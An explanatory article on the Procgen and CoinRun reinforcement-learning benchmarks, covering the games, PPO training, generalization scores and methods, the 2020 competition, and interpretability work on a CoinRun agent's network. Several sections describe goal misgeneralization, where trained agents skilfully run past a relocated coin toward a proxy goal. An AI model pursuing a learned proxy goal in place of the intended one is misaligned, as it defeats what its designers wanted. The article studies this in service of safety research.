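# Procgen and CoinRun as testbeds for goal misgeneralization and for interpreting reinforcement-learning agents

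## The games, the agents and the vocabulary

CoinRun and the Procgen Benchmark are small video games that OpenAI built for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. OpenAI released CoinRun in 2018 and Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun, in December 2019. Both use procedural generation, which means that a randomized program places the platforms, walls, enemies and prizes in each level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

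*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun because most benchmarks of the time trained and tested agents in the same environments, so agents could score well by memorizing them. OpenAI's post *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) announced a larger set of games, explaining that CoinRun alone probably did not cover the range of challenges that agents face. Other researchers later changed a game slightly after training and watched agents skilfully pursue the wrong goal. They also examined the trained networks to learn how they represent objects and goals.

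### Four games

All Procgen games share one interface. At each time step, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. It then chooses one of 15 button combinations: one or two arrow keys, no key, or one of six letter keys whose effect depends on the game. The game advances one step and returns a new image and a reward. In the four games below, the reward is zero at almost every step. One attempt at a level is called an episode.

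CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. In between are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, crates, and chasms that kill a player who falls in. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points in the Procgen version. An episode ends when the player takes the coin or dies, or, in the 2018 version, after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the 2018 paper, puts the average episode at about 100 steps. The image stays centred on the player and shows only part of the level, so for much of an episode the player has to head right without seeing the coin.

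In Maze the player is a mouse looking for one piece of cheese. It moves up, down, left and right, and nothing in the maze can kill it. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method that knocks out walls in random order until exactly one route joins any two open squares, and it picks a size between 3×3 and 25×25. The cheese lies at a random spot, and reaching it earns 10 points and completes the level. The default version shows the whole maze at once; a separate "memory" mode hides everything but a small patch around the mouse. (The 2018 paper also contains a game called RandomMazes, in which the agent always sees only a 9×9 patch. It is a different game.)

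In Heist, the player has to steal a gem behind locks in a maze. Each lock has one of three colours and opens only if the player has picked up the key of that colour. The game places keys and locks at random while keeping the level solvable, and a strip in the top right corner of the screen shows which keys the player holds. The maximum reward per episode is again 10. Unlike CoinRun and Maze, Heist requires the player to do several things in the right order, first collecting a key, then opening its lock, perhaps fetching another key, and finally taking the gem.

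Ninja, another of the 16 games, is a platform game like CoinRun but with narrower ledges. The player jumps between ledges, can hold a jump for several steps to make it stronger, and throws stars to clear bombs. The player gets the reward for reaching the mushroom at the end of the level, which also ends the episode. Each Procgen game has its own time limit, according to the *Procgen* documentation for EnvPool, a third-party library that runs the games.

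### Learning from pixels

An agent in these games starts training with no information about them, such as which object is the coin or that saws are deadly. Its *policy* is a function that takes the current image and gives a probability for each of the 15 actions. At each step, the program draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the function so that actions that bring in more reward become more probable.

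To judge an action, the training program needs some idea of how good a situation is, and this is the *value*. The value of an image is the total reward that the agent can expect from that point on under its current policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The Procgen experiments set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its 10 points, and one 500 steps away for about 61%. This gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. In CoinRun, where the coin is the only source of reward, the value is in effect the chance of getting the coin, discounted by the number of steps it takes to reach it.

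Most of the agents in the later studies are *actor-critic* agents, whose trained network has two outputs. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions, while the critic estimates the value. Training uses the critic's estimates as a standard for judging the actor, but they have no effect on play after training. Researchers can still compare what the critic rates highly with where the actor goes.

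The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that describes Procgen, list the settings that much of the later work took over. With those settings one round of PPO goes like this:

1. The current policy plays 256 copies of the game side by side for 256 steps each, which yields 65,536 images with the actions taken and the rewards received.
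2. For each step the program works out how far events beat the critic's forecast. The basic quantity is δ = r + γV(next image) − V(this image). Suppose the critic gives 6 before a jump and 8 after it, and the jump itself earns nothing: δ is 0.999 × 8 − 6, or about 2, so the jump went better than expected. Adding up the δ of this step and of later ones, with weights that shrink by about 5% a step, gives the *advantage* A of the action.
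3. The program adjusts the actor so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A, where "clip" cuts ρ off at those two limits. An action that had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well gains nothing more from this formula once it reaches 0.36. The limit keeps one lucky batch from overturning the policy. A small bonus for spread-out probabilities keeps the agent trying things.
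4. The program adjusts the critic so that its forecasts come closer to the rewards that followed.

The training algorithm goes through each batch three times, split into eight minibatches per pass, then discards it and collects a new one by playing again. A standard run of 200 million steps takes roughly 3,000 such rounds.

This procedure includes no description of the goal. PPO makes an action more likely in images similar to those where it led to reward, and which images count as similar depends on the features the network has learned to use. If a coin and a wall always appear together, the reward alone cannot determine which one the network should respond to.

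### The network behind the policy

The agent uses a convolutional neural network to turn pixels into probabilities. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a *channel*, and each number in the grid is an *activation*. Because the same filter passes over every position, a channel that responds to saws has high activations wherever there is a saw, so the grid is a rough map of where the saws are. These agents are attractive to study because a researcher can overlay a channel on the screen and see where it is active.

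Later layers take the channels of earlier ones as input, and pooling steps between them shrink the grid, so each number deeper in the network depends on a larger part of the screen. After the last convolutional layer, the network flattens the grid into one long list of numbers, which is no longer laid out like a map of the screen.

Most Procgen agents use the IMPALA network, which is named after a distributed training system that DeepMind published in 2018. Other researchers took the system's convolutional network and trained it with PPO instead. Its main components are residual blocks, groups of layers whose output is added to their input, so that information can also pass straight through. Cobbe and colleagues count three such blocks in the usual version. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, whose experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) brought these games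 into AI safety research, used this design with the actor and the critic on top of one shared stack of convolutional layers. The actor and the critic can still disagree, because each processes the shared features separately.

The standard Procgen agents have no memory. They see one image, act, and keep nothing of it for the next step.

### Two versions of CoinRun

An agent without memory cannot tell from a single frame of CoinRun whether a figure in mid-air is rising or falling, or how fast, and it needs to know this to land on a ledge. In the original game, Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares into the upper left corner of every image, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity. Agents also learned adequately when the network received several recent frames or had a memory, but painting in the velocity led to the fastest learning and better generalization.

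The Procgen version leaves the squares out by default, which according to the Procgen paper makes the game "significantly more difficult". OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, the guide that comes with the code, warns users of the older game about "subtle changes" and describes a setting, paint_vel_info, that puts the squares back. The original code, which Cobbe and colleagues released separately, is now archived and no longer updated.

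"An agent trained on CoinRun" can mean one that reads its speed from the corner of the screen or one that has no such display. This difference is central to a later dispute over what a CoinRun agent had learned.

### Unseen levels, unfamiliar levels and mistaken goals

A whole number called the seed determines every detail of a level. If an agent trains on seeds 0 to 499, the level from seed 500 is *unseen*, meaning that its layout is new to the agent. The same generator makes both training and unseen levels, with the same odds for every kind of platform and saw, and always puts the coin at the right end. Cobbe and colleagues tested their agents on unseen levels and used the drop from training score to test score to measure how far an agent had overfitted, that is, learned its particular levels instead of the game.

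Moving the coin in that level to a ledge in the middle makes the level *out of distribution*, meaning that the standard generator could never produce it. An agent's score on ordinary unseen levels is weak evidence of how it will behave on such a level.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so the task could be either to get the coin or to reach that end. A policy that pursues either goal earns the same reward in training and passes a test on unseen levels. Adding more levels does not help as long as the coin stays there. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, which were varied enough to teach an agent to jump and dodge almost anywhere but gave no information about which goal was the right one.

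The *intended goal* is to get the coin, which is what the agent is rewarded for. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*. It earns similar reward in training, but in other levels an agent can reach the end without getting the coin. An agent that clears the saws and chasms of the altered level, passes the coin and continues to the far wall shows *goal misgeneralization*. Its skills still work in the new situation, but it uses them to pursue the proxy goal. Running into a saw or getting stuck against a crate is instead a *capability failure*.

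The score alone does not distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, since the agent scores nothing in either case. A success can also mislead, because an agent that ignores coins will still pick up a displaced coin that lies on its way to the wall. Telling the two apart requires watching where the agent goes over many levels. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on whether a model of a goal-directed agent predicts the behaviour better than a model of a mechanism without goals.

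Goal misgeneralization is a different problem from a badly written reward. When a designer rewards the wrong thing, the agent does something unwanted and scores well for it. CoinRun's reward is correct in both the training levels and the altered ones, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly. The failure therefore can't be fixed by correcting the reward function.

Here, an agent has a "goal" if it behaves as if it were pursuing something. Several goals often fit the same behaviour, so any claim about which one the agent has is a hypothesis. For example, Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps running right might be heading for the tall wall that the coin always stood beside in training. Telling such goals apart requires either testing the agent on further altered levels, where the goals would lead to different behaviour, or examining its network.

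## Measuring how well agents handle unseen levels

The standard benchmark before CoinRun was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. An agent meets nearly the same situations on every attempt at a game, so a high score is not enough to tell whether it has learned to dodge and aim or has more or less memorized a series of moves that once worked.

An experiment in the Procgen paper shows how misleading training scores can be. Cobbe and colleagues put the levels of each game in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. The agent started every episode on the first level, advanced when it completed a level, and started over when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, scores collapsed, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned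 almost nothing about the game in general.

An earlier benchmark split the levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set. But the game has few levels, and agents generalized so poorly from them that progress was hard to measure.

### How many levels an agent needs

CoinRun has no shortage of levels, since its generator accepts about four billion seeds. Cobbe and colleagues also kept the game simple enough for existing algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy, given enough levels and training time. A low score on unseen levels therefore points to overfitting rather than a game that is too hard.

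The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight had a fixed set of levels, ranging from 100 to 16,000, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in total. The researchers then tested each agent over 10,000 episodes without further training, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh sets of levels. They did this with both the IMPALA network and the smaller Nature-CNN, a three-layer design from a 2015 paper on Atari games. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the set sizes.

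| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of them but fewer than a third of new ones. As the training set grows, the IMPALA agents' scores on training levels hardly change, while their scores on unseen levels triple. Cobbe and colleagues describe the smaller network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000, where the agent scores 19 points lower on new levels than on training levels. Earlier work on transfer in reinforcement learning had used far fewer levels.

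The agent in the last row almost never meets the same level twice, so it has nothing to memorize and its two scores should agree, but they differ slightly. Some of the gap in the other rows may therefore come from something other than overfitting.

A harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, scatters several coins over a larger level and gives a bonus for collecting them all. Agents overfitted there too, with training sets of up to about 4,000 levels. Past a certain point, adding training levels also raised the average training score, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of easy and hard levels works as a curriculum, and that a larger set gives the agent more chances to learn skills on easy levels that it can then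 use on hard ones.

### What narrows the gap

The table shows one remedy, which is to use a better network. An IMPALA variant with five residual blocks instead of three, and twice as many channels per layer, did better still. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns and were very slow to train.

Supervised learning has other standard remedies for overfitting, which reinforcement-learning researchers had seldom used, presumably because the remedies bring no visible benefit when the training levels are also the test levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried them on agents with 500 training levels:

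- L2 regularization penalizes large weights in the network. It clearly reduced the gap between training and unseen levels, and a penalty factor of 0.0001 worked best.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's activations during training. It helped less than L2 regularization, worked best at a share of 10%, and needed twice as many training steps.
- Data augmentation alters the images. Here the researchers covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, which improved scores on unseen levels.
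- Batch normalization rescales the activations in each layer to a common average and spread. It gave a significant boost.

Combining L2 regularization, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them, so they may address much the same weakness. Adding randomness during training helped more than any of them. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones and raising PPO's bonus for spread-out action probabilities each improved scores on unseen levels by a similar amount. These runs lasted 512 million steps, twice the usual length, because the randomness slowed learning. The researchers had little success combining randomness with the other remedies, and did not know why.

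### Sixteen games and two protocols

The Procgen paper extended the method to 16 games. Besides CoinRun, Maze, Heist and Ninja, the suite has three games of shooting and dodging in a spaceship (StarPilot, CaveFlyer and BossFight) and two more platform games (Jumper and Climber). Leaper, Chaser and Miner resemble the classics *Frogger*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Boulder Dash*, respectively. In the other four, the player throws balls at enemies (Dodgeball), collects fruit and avoids other objects (FruitBot), eats smaller fish (BigFish) or fires at pirate ships (Plunder).

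Cobbe and colleagues wanted each game's levels to vary as much as its rules allow, and they believe more than 99% of the levels can be solved. The games had to run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. They also had to depend mainly on recognizing objects and reacting to them, with little need for memory or special exploration methods.

Training on many levels also helped agents explore. When the researchers trained PPO on a single hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, it scored zero in every game after 200 million steps. With many levels, the agent sometimes gets an easy one, where it can find its first reward by luck.

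Each game has a hard and an easy setting, and each setting has its own recommended test of generalization:

| | Training levels | Training steps | GPU time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 200 million | about 24 hours |
| Easy | 200 | 25 million | about 3 hours |

After training, the researchers test the agent on the full range of levels that the generator can produce. A separate test measures sample efficiency, or how fast an agent learns, and uses the full range for both training and testing. The choice of 500 training levels comes from an experiment with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In many games, agents were just beginning to generalize at around 500 levels, which leaves room for better algorithms to improve. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The number of levels later became important for interpretability too, because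 of the hypothesis that agents develop interpretable features only if their training levels are diverse enough.

Scores in different games have different ranges, so averaging them requires a common scale. For each game, the normalized score is

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the agent's average reward per episode, R_max is the best achievable or practical score, and R_min is the score of an agent that trained with its images blanked out. In CoinRun R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so an average of 8 points becomes 0.6.

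CoinRun's R_min of 5 means that an agent with no memory and a blank screen, which can only press buttons at fixed odds, apparently reaches the coin in about half of all levels. It presumably does so by pressing right and jumping most of the time, with no notion of a coin. An agent that can see, and has learned only to dodge saws and otherwise go right, could score close to the maximum, since unseen levels come from the same generator and have the coin in the same place. A high score under either protocol is therefore good evidence that the agent can get through new levels, but no evidence about which goal it has learned. CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters its coins, would not have rewarded running right in the same way, but it is not among the 16 games.

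The Procgen paper also tested the effect of model size by doubling and quadrupling the number of channels in the IMPALA network, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16 respectively. Larger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels, although some games benefited much more than others. Nature-CNN, which had worked on CoinRun, almost completely failed to learn on the full suite.

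### Training the actor and the critic apart

Much of the later work changed the training algorithm but kept the games and protocols the same. One line of this work focuses on the actor and the critic, which usually share most of one network. Sharing helps because the critic's training produces features that the actor can use. When OpenAI's researchers gave PPO two separate networks, it did far worse on Procgen. But with a shared network, improving the critic can disturb the actor, and both must train on the same data for the same number of passes.

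Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, proposed a compromise known as PPG. It uses two networks and alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent plays and the program trains the policy network and the value network separately, with the usual PPO formulas and one pass over each batch. After 32 batches, or about two million images, the phase ends. The program has stored every image along with a target for its value.
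2. The program records the probabilities that the current policy gives to each action in each stored image.
3. In the auxiliary phase, the program goes through the stored images six times. The policy network has a spare output that predicts the value, and the program trains this output to match the stored targets. At the same time it penalizes any change in the action probabilities it has just recorded. The quantity to minimize is L_aux + β·KL(old policy, new policy), where L_aux is the prediction error, KL is a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β is 1.
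4. The value network trains on the same images, and the next policy phase begins.

The spare output, which the agent never uses to choose actions, is meant to teach the policy network features that are useful for predicting reward. The penalty keeps the agent's behaviour nearly unchanged during this training. In nearly every game, PPG reached a given score in fewer steps than a well-tuned PPO. One pass over the data was about optimal for training PPG's actor, whereas PPO does best with three. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra passes mainly benefit its critic.

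They measured speed of learning on the full range of levels and did not test generalization from a limited set. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) tested this in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and argued that sharing a network between the policy and the value function contributes to overfitting. Their example is a pair of Ninja levels that begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The right first move in both is to go right, but the starting values differ because the reward of 10 is further away in the longer level. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reward is worth about 9.8 at the start of the short level and 9.5 at the start of the long one.

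An agent can infer a level's length from the first image only through details that happen to identify the level, such as the colour of the background. A critic that must predict the value accurately on 200 training levels therefore learns to recognize backgrounds. If the actor shares the critic's features, it may also come to depend on the background, which is different in a new level.

Their remedy, called DAAC, has a value network that the actor never touches. The policy network still needs a second task to help it learn good features, so it predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. A good jump is good by roughly the same amount whether 20 or 40 steps remain, so predicting the advantage gives the network less reason to memorize levels. The policy network maximizes

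J = J_π + α_s·S − α_a·L_A

where J_π is PPO's clipped objective, S is the bonus for spread-out probabilities, L_A is the squared error of the predicted advantage, and the two α's are weights.

A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network (the discriminator) that receives the policy network's features for two images from the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network is trained to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which removes information from its features about how much of the level remains.

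Raileanu and Fergus trained all their agents on the easy protocol's 200 levels for 25 million steps. They compared these agents with earlier methods, including Prioritized Level Replay, which chooses the levels an agent trains on, and UCB-DrAC, which trains the actor and the critic to produce the same outputs for altered copies of an image. Scores are scaled so that PPO's is 100.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
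|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG clearly leads on the training levels but scores below DAAC on unseen ones, as one would expect if the critic's influence on the policy network causes overfitting. The opponent in IDAAC adds only 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 6 across ten runs, so the averages are weak evidence that it matters.

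The evidence for the explanation itself comes from two further experiments. When Raileanu and Fergus kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage, scores on unseen levels fell in the four games they tried. They also trained ordinary PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels and found that agents with less accurate critics generalized better. The second finding is weaker evidence, because training on more levels makes values harder to predict and generalization easier, whether or not the networks share anything. Raileanu and Fergus admit that they have no firm theoretical account of why predicting the advantage helps.

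The optimal agent in the Ninja example ignores the background and goes right, because the goal, a mushroom, is always to the right. As in CoinRun, the benchmark doesn't require the agent to take the mushroom into account.

### The 2020 competition

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a Procgen competition in 2020, with 545 registered participants from 44 countries. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted training code rather than trained agents, and the organizers ran it on their own machines, so they could include four games that no participant had seen. The agents still trained on each of these games before the test, so the hidden games tested whether a training method worked on new games, not whether a trained agent could play an unfamiliar one.

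Each agent could train for up to 8 million steps and two hours on a single graphics processor, much less than even the easy protocol allows. In the generalization track, it trained on 200 levels per game and then played 1,000 random ones. Each trial's score was the average over all 20 games on the normalized scale from 0 to 1, and a team's final score was the best of its three trials.

| Team | Algorithm | Generalization | Sample efficiency |
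|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Three Thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won both tracks, using a single-network version of PPG, randomly shifted images and a small penalty for doing nothing. MSRL came second without changing the PPO algorithm itself. The team added L2 regularization and searched systematically for better settings and a larger network, which raised PPO's score from 0.20 to 0.53. (One passage of the organizers' report lists PPG as the method of both top teams, but its results table and MSRL's own description list PPO for MSRL.) So when a new algorithm beats a PPO baseline on Procgen, some of the advantage may come from the baseline's settings.

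Teams that learned fast also did not always generalize well. Three Thirds ranked sixth for sample efficiency, ahead of MSRL, but tenth for generalization. Mohanty and colleagues list careful tuning and modified networks among the changes that helped most. Data augmentation helped some teams but not others. TRI used it in its winning entry, while MSRL found no benefit. Networks with memory were too slow for the time limit.

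Gamma found that an agent that always took its most probable action sometimes got stuck, a problem that would come up again. A wrong move left the screen unchanged, so the agent repeated it. Sampling actions from the policy avoided this, but the agent then died too often in unfamiliar levels. As a compromise, Gamma sharpened the probabilities before sampling, and its scores rose in every game.

### Where the scores stand

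Researchers still use the easy protocol's 200 training levels. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) presents a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of its input, and claims a significant improvement on unseen Procgen levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) applies the same test to a method that learns the value of each action instead of training an actor.

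It is hard to say who holds the record because the two leading scores can't be converted into each other. IDAAC's 163.7 is relative to one implementation of PPO after 25 million steps, while the competition's 0.608 is on the normalized scale, after 8 million steps and with four extra games. Published scores also seldom include what an agent would score by pressing buttons at random on the same levels, a more basic problem examined in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026).

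Keshari, an independent researcher, trained PPO agents on eight of the games with 200 easy levels and 8 million steps, six runs per game. He tested each agent on 100 unseen levels in two ways, once drawing actions from the policy's probabilities and once always taking the most probable action, and had a random player play the same levels. These are the average scores in three of the games:

| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
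|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

The same Miner network scores five times as high as chance under one rule for choosing actions, but worse than chance when it always takes the most probable action. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action gave the higher score in all six runs. One possible cause of the low Miner score is that several of the 15 buttons do the same thing. Three of them move the player left, so an agent that strongly prefers left may split that probability among them, leaving a different action as the most probable. Keshari tested this by first adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons, and the scores did not recover. He thinks it more likely that the agents keep repeating a failing move in situations a random player would eventually escape, which fits what Gamma saw in 2020.

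Keshari examined the public code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 test on unseen levels. All 11 sample their actor-critic agents' actions, but nine inherit this choice from a default or from the training code. He does not claim that any published score is wrong.

The agents' CoinRun score in the table, 5.72 points, is well above random play, but it is only 0.14 on the normalized scale, not far above the agent with the blank screen. The agents did worse on Heist, where those that drew their actions from the policy completed about 29% of the unseen levels, compared with about 32% for random play. In longer runs of 25 million steps, which also used more parallel copies of the game, the agents' score on their training levels rose to 6.94, about twice the random score, but their score on unseen levels stayed at 3.00.

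Keshari's agents were weak, averaging 0.19 on the normalized scale in the 8-million-step runs, about the level of the competition's untuned baseline. He also left out the reward scaling that most PPO implementations for Procgen include. These weaknesses probably don't explain the Heist result, because he reads the Procgen paper's own curve for unseen easy Heist levels as ending near 2. So there is still no sign that what a PPO agent learns about keys and locks from 200 training levels carries over to a new Heist level. Larger training sets, better-tuned settings or other algorithms may do better.

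## Reading what a CoinRun agent sees

A score on unseen levels measures how well an agent plays, not what it responds to on the screen. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues at OpenAI tried to find this out for CoinRun by examining an agent's network. They looked for the objects its layers detect and worked out how much each one raises or lowers the critic's estimate of the agent's chances of success.

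### A network that is easier to read

The team trained an agent without memory on the original CoinRun, with its speed display. After about 2 billion steps of PPO, roughly eight times as many as Cobbe and colleagues used, the agent failed about one level in 200.

Its network is a simplified IMPALA. The researchers removed the residual connections, so that all information has to pass through every layer, and cut the convolutional layers from 12 to five. The smaller number of layers seemed to make the most difference. The larger network spread the features that locate objects over several layers and mixed them with features that were harder to understand, while the smaller one concentrated them in its third layer. (Other researchers later reused this small network to study an agent in Heist.)

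The third layer has 32 channels. Each activation in it depends on a 24 by 24 patch of the 64 by 64 pixel screen, so it can detect a saw or a coin but not the layout of the level.

### From channels to named objects

The researchers let the agent play, saved a few thousand images from widely spaced moments, and recorded the third layer's activations for each image. They arranged the activations in a table M, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the 32 channels.

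They then simplified the table with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

M ≈ W·H, with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a *direction*, a mix of the 32 channels in fixed proportions. W gives the amount of each direction at each spot. Neither table contains negative numbers, so the directions can't cancel each other out. In this agent, most directions consisted almost entirely of one channel, so NMF mainly picked out the channels that mattered.

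To label a direction, the researchers found the spots where it was strongest and looked at the patches of screen around them. If every patch contained a coin, they called the direction a coin feature. Among 16 directions, they found features for coins, saws, the left edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. Some labels are less precise, such as "agent or enemy moving right".

The labels can be inaccurate because they are based on the most extreme examples. The direction labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responds to platforms without saws during play, even though all the patches chosen for it contain saws. A feature can also respond to different things in different parts of the screen. When the researchers looked up the strongest example for each position separately, the coin feature also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when the agent was running right at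 full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the network could use the same channel for both.

Knowing what a feature detects doesn't show whether it affects anything, so the next step was attribution. Let A(x) be the third layer's activations for an image x, and F the rest of the network up to the critic's output, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of F, meaning how fast the value changes as that activation changes. But the slope can be misleading. Suppose the value rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the slope is zero, so the method attributes none of the rise to it.

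The team instead used *integrated gradients*, a method that averages the slope while all the activations grow from zero to their actual size:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ∇F is the list of slopes, α runs from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is how much the value rose. The researchers approximated the integral by averaging over ten points. The attributions of all the activations add up to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the critic's prediction when every activation in the layer is zero, which is about equal to its average prediction. A positive attribution means that the activation raised the predicted value, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

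The researchers got clearer results by applying NMF to the attributions themselves, because this favours features that influence the value over features that are merely active. Attributions can be negative, so they first split the table into its positive and negative parts and stacked one on top of the other. The result was an interactive video of the agent playing, with coloured circles marking the objects that raised or lowered the value at each moment.

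### Missed saws and imaginary coins

With this display, the team could usually work out why the agent had failed a level. In one case, an enemy walked in front of a saw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it steered towards the hidden saw, and by the time the saw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on dropped below the edge of the screen, and the agent did not move far enough to the right. The agent's actions are sampled from its policy, and unlucky samples often contributed to failures too.

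To find errors in the critic, the researchers searched for steps with an unusually high or low advantage, and found two "hallucinations". In one, the value, roughly the agent's chance of getting the coin, jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the saw feature responded to the agent itself, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

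Attributions can be hard to interpret. In one image, a saw feature had a positive attribution at one spot and a negative one right beside it. The team's best guess is that this happens because some things always appear together. For example, the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. One network could add 1 point for each, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same value in ordinary levels, but if the wall appeared without the coin, the first network would raise the value and the second would lower it. Attributions on ordinary levels are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave once someone moves the coin. Langosco and colleagues later applied the same method to levels where they had moved it.

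### Blinding the agent to saws

A label such as "saw feature" is a hypothesis, and the team tested it by editing the network. If the direction v really carries the information about saws, then removing it should make the agent run into saws and leave its other skills intact. The edit uses the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which deletes whatever part of a list of activations points along v and keeps the rest. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that this layer no longer received anything along v. Since v was nearly a single channel, this came close to disconnecting that channel. They made a second edited agent in the same way by removing a feature for enemies moving left, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

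| Agent | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the saw feature, the agent died on saws about 34 times as often, and its other failures did not increase. The second edit was almost as specific. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, but enemies can turn around after the agent fails to notice them.

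The last row shows what complete blindness would look like. The unedited agent, playing a version of the game in which it could not see the saws at all, died on them in 32.20% of levels. Measured against that, the edit achieved

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

or about 39% of full blindness. The researchers also tried repeating the edit on further directions, but could not get beyond roughly 50% without damaging other skills. So the network has other ways of detecting saws that the display did not reveal. The experiment is strong evidence that the feature does what its label claims, and equally strong evidence that the labelled features are an incomplete account of the network.

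### Clouds of colour

*Feature visualization* is another well-known method for finding out what a part of a network responds to. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient until the image activates a chosen channel as strongly as possible. This produces recognizable textures and parts of objects in networks trained to classify photographs, but in the CoinRun agent it gave only featureless clouds of colour, except in the first layer.

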